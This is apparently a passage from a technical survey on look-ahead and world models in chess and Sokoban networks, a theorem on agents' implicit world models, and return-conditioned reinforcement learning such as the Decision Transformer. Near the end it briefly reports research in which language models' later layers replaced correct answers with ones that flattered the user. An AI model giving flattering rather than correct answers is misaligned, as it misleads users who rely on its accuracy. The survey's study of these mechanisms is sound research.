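Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

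Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, confirmed how much the type of position matters. The same attention head was the most important in puzzles with such a reply but mattered less in others. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although probes predicted it with low accuracy. The network appeared to consider alternatives, since disrupting the squares of one winning line often made it choose another. It seems to have learned look-ahead for particular kinds of tactics, with similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves, rather than a search that works equally well in every position.

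### Winning moves that later layers discard

The network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied the network's final output step to each layer to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, this gave the winning move at a middle layer but a different move at the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 45.6% of which ended in checkmate.

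The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Patching the later move's square had a similar effect, the same attention head carried the information, and a probe predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves.

To test whether this caused the errors, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift may make the network play more boldly in general, as well as restoring moves it had already found.

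The training target doesn't explain the errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the network's training targets, and it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the policy chose. The policy and value outputs therefore disagreed even though they share most of their layers, much as the actor and critic disagreed in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent. The full chess engine found the winning moves when given enough search.

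*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* follows one such mistake in a different Leela network. It approximates the network's layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that researchers can trace how one feature affects another. In the position it studies, White's queen can checkmate on h7, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture.

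The cause was partly a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%, and leaving it on the board but switching off the feature that detects it had nearly the same effect. The probability also depended on the opponent's defences. It fell to 9.3% when a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook was copied onto h7.

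Across many positions, the most important features for the network's top two moves overlapped by only about 7%. This suggests the network evaluates different moves largely in parallel, whereas MuZero's search examines one path at a time. The account of the missed checkmate, however, is based on a detailed study of one position.

### What probes and interventions can establish

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make their agent take a different action, either by editing channels directly or by using probes. For box moves, direct editing worked 86.3% of the time and probes worked 82.5%. For the agent's own moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

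Interventions can show that the network uses the information, but a failed intervention is harder to interpret. In chess, patching the squares of the opponent's moves had little effect, yet Cruz's probes could read those moves from the network. The information may be spread over several places, so that changing one isn't enough. A successful edit can also mislead if it pushes the network into a state that never occurs in normal play.

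Neither method by itself distinguishes planning from recognising a familiar pattern. A network could represent "rook to h4" because it has computed the consequences of the sacrifice, or because that move usually follows in similar positions. The Sokoban evidence is stronger because Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights that extend, compare and discard routes. But even a correctly identified mechanism may not determine the output, as the forgotten puzzles show.

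### A theorem about agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, whatever its design. Their method recovers an agent's world model from its policy and goals. Planning, by comparison, finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model.

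The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals (for example, reaching a state, taking an action there and getting a certain result) or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

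Suppose a stiff door opens with probability 0.7 whenever the agent pushes it, then swings shut. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability tells the agent to push the door ten times and offers it two ways to succeed. Either the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. Each option requires a different first action, so that action reveals the agent's choice.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best choice |
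|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than r |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most r |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

An optimal agent switches at r = 7, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 7/10. With δ = 0.5, an agent may choose the worse option if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The worse option meets this condition at r = 6 and r = 7 but not at r = 5 or r = 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

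Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers a complete transition model. If the true probability is P and the estimate is P̂, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With δ = 0.5 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.01 for goals of depth 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.02, twice the event's probability, so the agent may know nothing about the event.

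The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. To open a door, for example, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's optimal policy.

An experiment tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the error of the recovered models. The models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle.

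### Random agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose actions at random, if δ is below 0.5. At 0.5, an agent could choose between the two options by flipping a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. "Exactly seven openings in ten tries" covers 120 different sequences of results, but offering the agent a choice between two sequences at a time is enough. For example, an optimal agent prefers three openings in a row (a chance of 0.34) to one failure (0.30), but prefers one failure to four openings in a row (0.24). These two choices alone place the probability of an opening between 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't act at random, the error with such goals shrinks in proportion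 to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

The second extension covers agents that can't see the full state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its first action, the agent can wander at random until it has made the required number of attempts. It needs to know the hidden probability only to choose its first action. Cifuentes points out that the agent could achieve such a goal without noticing, and that the result may fail if slow success counts for less. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the hidden dynamics at all.

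### A recoverable model need not be a component

A program could choose its actions by looking them up in a table that lists the right action for every goal and every possible history. It would predict nothing and never plan, but Richens and colleagues' method would still recover the door's probability from it. The information is in the pattern of choices across many goals, and no single decision has to use all of it. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

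The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an accurate model but a poor planner may fail too many goals for the theorem to apply, even though a probe might still find the model.

The Sokoban and chess networks fall outside the theorem because each has only one goal. An experimenter can't give the Sokoban agent another goal, such as pushing a box into a particular corner, and learn something from the agent's choice. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why these networks learned to look ahead, and it doesn't conflict with He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's model is unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes.

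An explicit model like MuZero's is easier to test, because an experimenter can feed it any actions. Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect the Sokoban network's channels by hand and recovered only parts of a transition model. The Sokoban network's goal would also be harder to change, because it has no separate reward predictor or value function that a designer could replace.

But having separate parts for the model and planning doesn't guarantee a better model or better play. The movement rules in the Sokoban network's kernels needed only a simple adjustment to work on a puzzle with 16 times the area. Bush and colleagues also cite results in which DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

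None of these experiments studied a language model. Sandmann and colleagues cite work in which researchers could read a correct answer from a language model's middle layers, but later layers replaced it with a wrong one that matched false examples or flattered the user. This resembles the forgotten chess puzzles, but it doesn't show that the language models found their answers by looking ahead. The theorem would apply to an agent built on a language model only if the agent met the required success rate on deep goals. Richens and colleagues ran their tests only in small artificial environments.

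## What happens when the desired return is an input to one network?

The Sokoban and chess networks each learned a single goal during training. With a return-conditioned model, the user instead sets the goal at the start of each episode by entering a desired return, and the network chooses actions that accompanied such returns in its training data. The network has no reward predictor or value function that a designer could edit, so the requested return is the main way to change what it does.

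### Turning outcomes into commands

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed swapping the usual roles of rewards and actions. A value function can take an action as input and predict the return that follows. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the network instead takes a command such as "get this much reward within this many steps" and predicts an action.

Training examples are labeled in hindsight with the return the agent collected. If an agent collected 3 points in 20 steps, those steps become an example of how to do that, even if its designer hoped for 10 points. Any stretch of past experience can serve as an example, so a record of 1,000 steps provides about half a million examples.

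In a small environment, the program could learn by counting. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, define the probability of action a in state s, given a request for return R in h steps, as

B(a | s, R, h) = N(a, s, R, h) / N(s, R, h)

Here N(s, R, h) is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s, last h steps and earn a total reward of R, and N(a, s, R, h) is the number of those that begin with action a. In the paper's small example, one action gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state whose only action gives −1, while another gives 1 and ends the episode. A request for a return of 1 selects the first action if the horizon is two steps and the other if it is one step.

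A neural network replaces the counts so that the agent can respond to requests it has never seen. To improve the agent, Srivastava and colleagues keep only its best episodes and request returns between those episodes' average return and one standard deviation above it. The agent may then stop meeting requests for low returns, because it trained on them only at the beginning.

### The Decision Transformer

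Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed recordings. Their program replaces each reward in a trajectory with the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. If the rewards are 0, 2, 0 and 1, the returns-to-go are 3, 3, 1 and 1. The trajectory then becomes the sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

A transformer reads the last few dozen steps of this sequence and learns to predict each action from everything before it. The loss covers only the actions. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, but this didn't improve performance.

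To run the agent, the user chooses the first return-to-go. After each step, the program subtracts the reward that the agent has just received:

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − rₜ

If the user asks for 3 and the agent earns 2, the next request is 1.

A planner deciding whether to pick up the key would compare the next state, reward and value for each action. The Decision Transformer outputs only a probability for each action. It may represent consequences internally, as the Sokoban network does, but its output doesn't show what would happen if the agent left the key behind or how much return the agent would lose. A user can vary the requested return and see how the actions change, but can't get an explanation for them from the network.

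Chen and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the agent passes through three rooms and earns a reward at the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard value-based method for learning from recordings. However, imitating only the successful episodes worked just as well, at 95.1%, so requesting a high return did little more than filter the data on this task.

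With less data, the unsuccessful episodes were useful too. When trained on 1% of a large set of *Breakout* recordings, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, where 100 is a professional player's level. A model that imitated only the best 10% of those recordings scored 28.5, and one that imitated all of them scored 138.9.

Emmons et al. (2021) found in *RvS* that the method doesn't need a transformer. Their network has two layers and takes only the current state and the desired outcome as inputs. The outcome can be an average future reward or a goal state. When they tuned the network's size carefully, it was competitive with much more complex methods in every group of tasks they tried, though it was comparatively weak on random data. Its prediction error on held-out data did not reliably predict its performance, which is a case of objective mismatch without an explicit world model.

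### Asking for a lucky outcome

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, used Bayes' rule to derive what such a network learns from unlimited data. If β is the behaviour policy, the network's policy for a requested return R is

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The network starts from the recorded behaviour and makes an action more likely if it produced the requested return more often than average.

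Suppose a safe action always pays 4, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays nothing. The recordings contain both equally often. A return of 10 then occurs with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and a request for 10 gives

π(gamble | 10) = 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1

A return of 4 occurs with probability 0.5 and comes only from the safe action, so π(safe | 4) = 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1.

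| Requested return | Chosen action | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gamble | 2 |
| 4 | Safe | 4 |
| 0 | Gamble | 2 |

Asking the network for a return of 10 therefore earns half as much on average as asking for 4, and no more than asking for 0. More data would not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. The network learns from winning gambles how to earn 10 and from losing gambles how to earn 0, but it never averages the two returns.

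In this example, the user can avoid the problem by asking for 4. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a case in which no request works. The data contain three actions equally often. One always pays 1, and the other two lose on average. But one of the losing actions, with an average of −2.5, pays 1 half the time, so a request for 1 selects it in a third of cases. The average return is then

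⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. In the first example, the gamble wins in every recording that earned 10, but it wins only 20% of the time in the environment. The safe action has the same result in the recordings that earned 4 as it does in the environment.

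The formula also contains β, so the same request can produce different behaviour with different recordings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which one action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 (they use a general ε in place of 0.1). If the recorded agent chose the better action only 10% of the time, both actions account for equally many returns of 1. When asked for a return of 1, the network then chooses each action half the time and gets 0.5 on average, whereas always choosing the better action would average 0.9.

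### When a request succeeds

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method gets close to the requested return under three conditions:

- Each action nearly always has the same result in a given state. The chance of a different result is at most ε.
- From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earned the requested return.
- The request stays consistent during the episode, falling by exactly the reward received.

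If an episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and 10 steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, the bound is 120, which is more than any agent could earn, so it guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero and the agent earns exactly what the user requested. If the user requests the best possible return and the recordings contain it, the agent follows an optimal policy.

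The condition on α can be hard to meet even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with H steps in which the return that would identify the better first action appears in at most one in 10^(H/2) recordings. With 20 steps, that is one in ten billion. A value-based method only needs data containing the individual transitions, because it can calculate the return of a path that no recording follows.

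They also trained agents on random walks of a point across a plane. When the reward increased gradually towards the goal, return conditioning worked well, although a value-based method did better. They then surrounded the goal with a ring where the reward was −1 per step. Most walks that reached the goal had spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so few or none had a positive return, and the return-conditioned agents didn't learn to achieve one.

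### Joining parts of different trajectories

Suppose some recorded episodes start in front of the key, and the agent sometimes picks it up but then wanders until time runs out. Others start with the key in hand, and the agent goes through the door to the goal. Together they contain a complete route. A Bellman update would pass the goal's value back to the state with the key in hand, then to the action of picking it up. But no episode that started in front of the key received any reward, so a request for a return of 1 from there matches nothing in the data.

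Researchers call the missing ability stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved with a similar example that return conditioning can fail to stitch even with unlimited data, then tested whether neural networks would stitch anyway by generalising. In the easier test, copying the usual first moves led to the start of a successful path. RvS did almost as well as value-based methods, but the Decision Transformer failed completely. It reads the history of the episode, and every recording with that history had continued past the turning. RvS also failed when the data included recordings that led elsewhere from the start.

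Access to history sometimes helps. Chen and colleagues found that limiting the Decision Transformer to the latest step reduced its score in Pong from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that history helps the network work out which of several policies produced the recordings.

### Asking for more than the data contain

A network may still extrapolate beyond the returns it has seen. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, Chen and colleagues could request more than the best recorded episode had earned, which they took as evidence that the Decision Transformer can sometimes extrapolate. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, show that such requests can also make an agent worse. They trained RvS on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots, and measured both requests and results on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100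 is an expert's level:

| Robot and recordings | Score for request of 70 | Score for request of 90 | Score for request of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, medium policy | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| Two-legged walker, medium and expert policies | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

The medium policy that produced the half cheetah's recordings performs far below expert level, so all three requests are for returns the network has rarely or never seen. The walker's recordings include an expert's, so the network has seen examples of high returns. A user who didn't know what the recordings contained couldn't tell which request would work best.

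### Repairs

Most repairs restore some of the information that a world model or value function would provide. Schmidhuber suggested in 2019 that agents in random environments should receive requests for expected rewards. In the gamble example, this would label the safe action 4 and the gamble 2, so requesting the highest label would select the safe action.

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, learns such labels from recorded trajectories. It sorts the trajectories into groups using a network trained on two competing objectives: the group should help predict the agent's actions, but it should not help a dynamics model predict the environment's next state. A group of only winning gambles would violate the second objective, because knowing the group would reveal the gamble's outcome. ESPER then labels each trajectory with its group's average return and trains an ordinary return-conditioned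 model on the labels.

In the sliding-tile game *2048*, simplified so that the agent earns 1 for making a tile of 128, the best average return was 0.81 for ESPER, 0.70 for CQL and 0.57 for the Decision Transformer. Training on all five million frames instead of 5% of the recordings did not improve the Decision Transformer. But ESPER can fail if it can't learn a reasonably good dynamics model.

*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the return with the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the state. The safe action has a value of 4, the gamble has a value of 2, and the state has a value of 3, so the two actions have advantages of +1 and −1. ACT learns the values with Bellman updates, which lets it stitch trajectories. Another network estimates the highest advantage available in each state, so the user no longer has to choose a number. Gao and colleagues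 report results on par with the best value-based methods for recorded data.

A user can also ask for at least a certain return instead of an exact one. In the example, a request for at least 4 matches every safe action and a fifth of the gambles, so the network selects the safe action with probability 5/6 and the average return is 3.67. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can learn to follow commands about how its return should compare with a given number, in simple choices between actions and in Cart Pole.

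*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) introduces UNREST, a self-driving agent that estimates how much each new state changes the predicted return. Where the changes are small, UNREST conditions only on the rewards up to the next uncertain moment. Where they are large, such as at a junction with other traffic, it ignores returns and imitates the recorded driver. In a driving simulator, it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than strong alternatives in familiar scenarios and 6.5 points higher in new ones.

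R²CSL, a 2025 fix by Liu and colleagues, addresses stitching. At every step, it requests the highest return that any recorded episode earned from the current state. In the key example, the request is 0 at the start and becomes 1 once the agent holds the key. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that a consistent request would produce. But this guarantee can't hold where returns depend on luck. In the gamble example, R²CSL would gamble because the highest recorded return is 10.

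Even when luck plays no part, the agent has to reach the key before the request changes, and an agent asked for a return of 0 only imitates what the recorded agents did at the start. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the method to look several steps ahead. They prove that, with enough steps, the extended method finds the best policy the recordings support.

On nine sets of D4RL recordings, the average scores were:

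| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| RvS, fixed request of 70, 90 or 110 | 54.5, 58.2 or 55.9 |
| RvS with R²CSL | 66.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| Decision Transformer with R²CSL | 76.4 |
| R²CSL with a learned value function | 85.0 |
| QT, which also uses a learned value function | 89.8 |

Much of the gain for RvS comes from no longer having to guess a suitable desired return. The Decision Transformer, whose scores come from its original paper, improved by less than 2 points. The agents with a learned value function clearly outperformed the rest.

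Stitching remains difficult. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, and the recordings contain few complete routes. RvS succeeded in at most 0.2% of episodes in the medium-sized mazes, and R²CSL raised this only to about 0.5%. As of August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still calls stitching "the central limitation" of the Decision Transformer.

### Is a return a good way to state a goal?

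A user can easily set the desired return and change it without retraining. The desired return can also control behaviour precisely. In Pong and on two of the simulated robots, Chen and colleagues found that the returns they obtained almost perfectly matched the returns they requested over a wide range, so a user can request mediocre play as well as good play. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same Bayes' rule formula to several returns at once, so a user could set a separate target for each of several objectives.

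A desired return specifies how much reward the agent should earn, but not how to earn it. In CoinRun, every successful training episode would be labeled 10, whether the network had learned to approach the coin or the wall beside it. Requesting a return of 10 therefore wouldn't specify which of these two goals the designer intended.

The number also refers to the rewards in the recordings, even if the environment's rewards have since changed. In the example with two exits, a request for 4 would send the agent to the first exit even after its reward had fallen to 1. A user who knows about the change could send the agent to the other exit without retraining by asking for 2, that exit's reward, but this works only because the old return happens to identify the right behaviour.

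Emmons and colleagues compared returns with goals as inputs and found that the better choice depended on the task. In AntMaze, their agent received the goal's location and outperformed all the value-based methods they tested. The location specifies where to go, while the return distinguishes only success from failure. Using goals doesn't solve the problem of luck, because Paster and colleagues' theorem also applies to final states. It also requires the designer to know how the reward is defined and to describe success as a state. Emmons and colleagues didn't use goals for the running robots, because running has no obvious final state to aim for.
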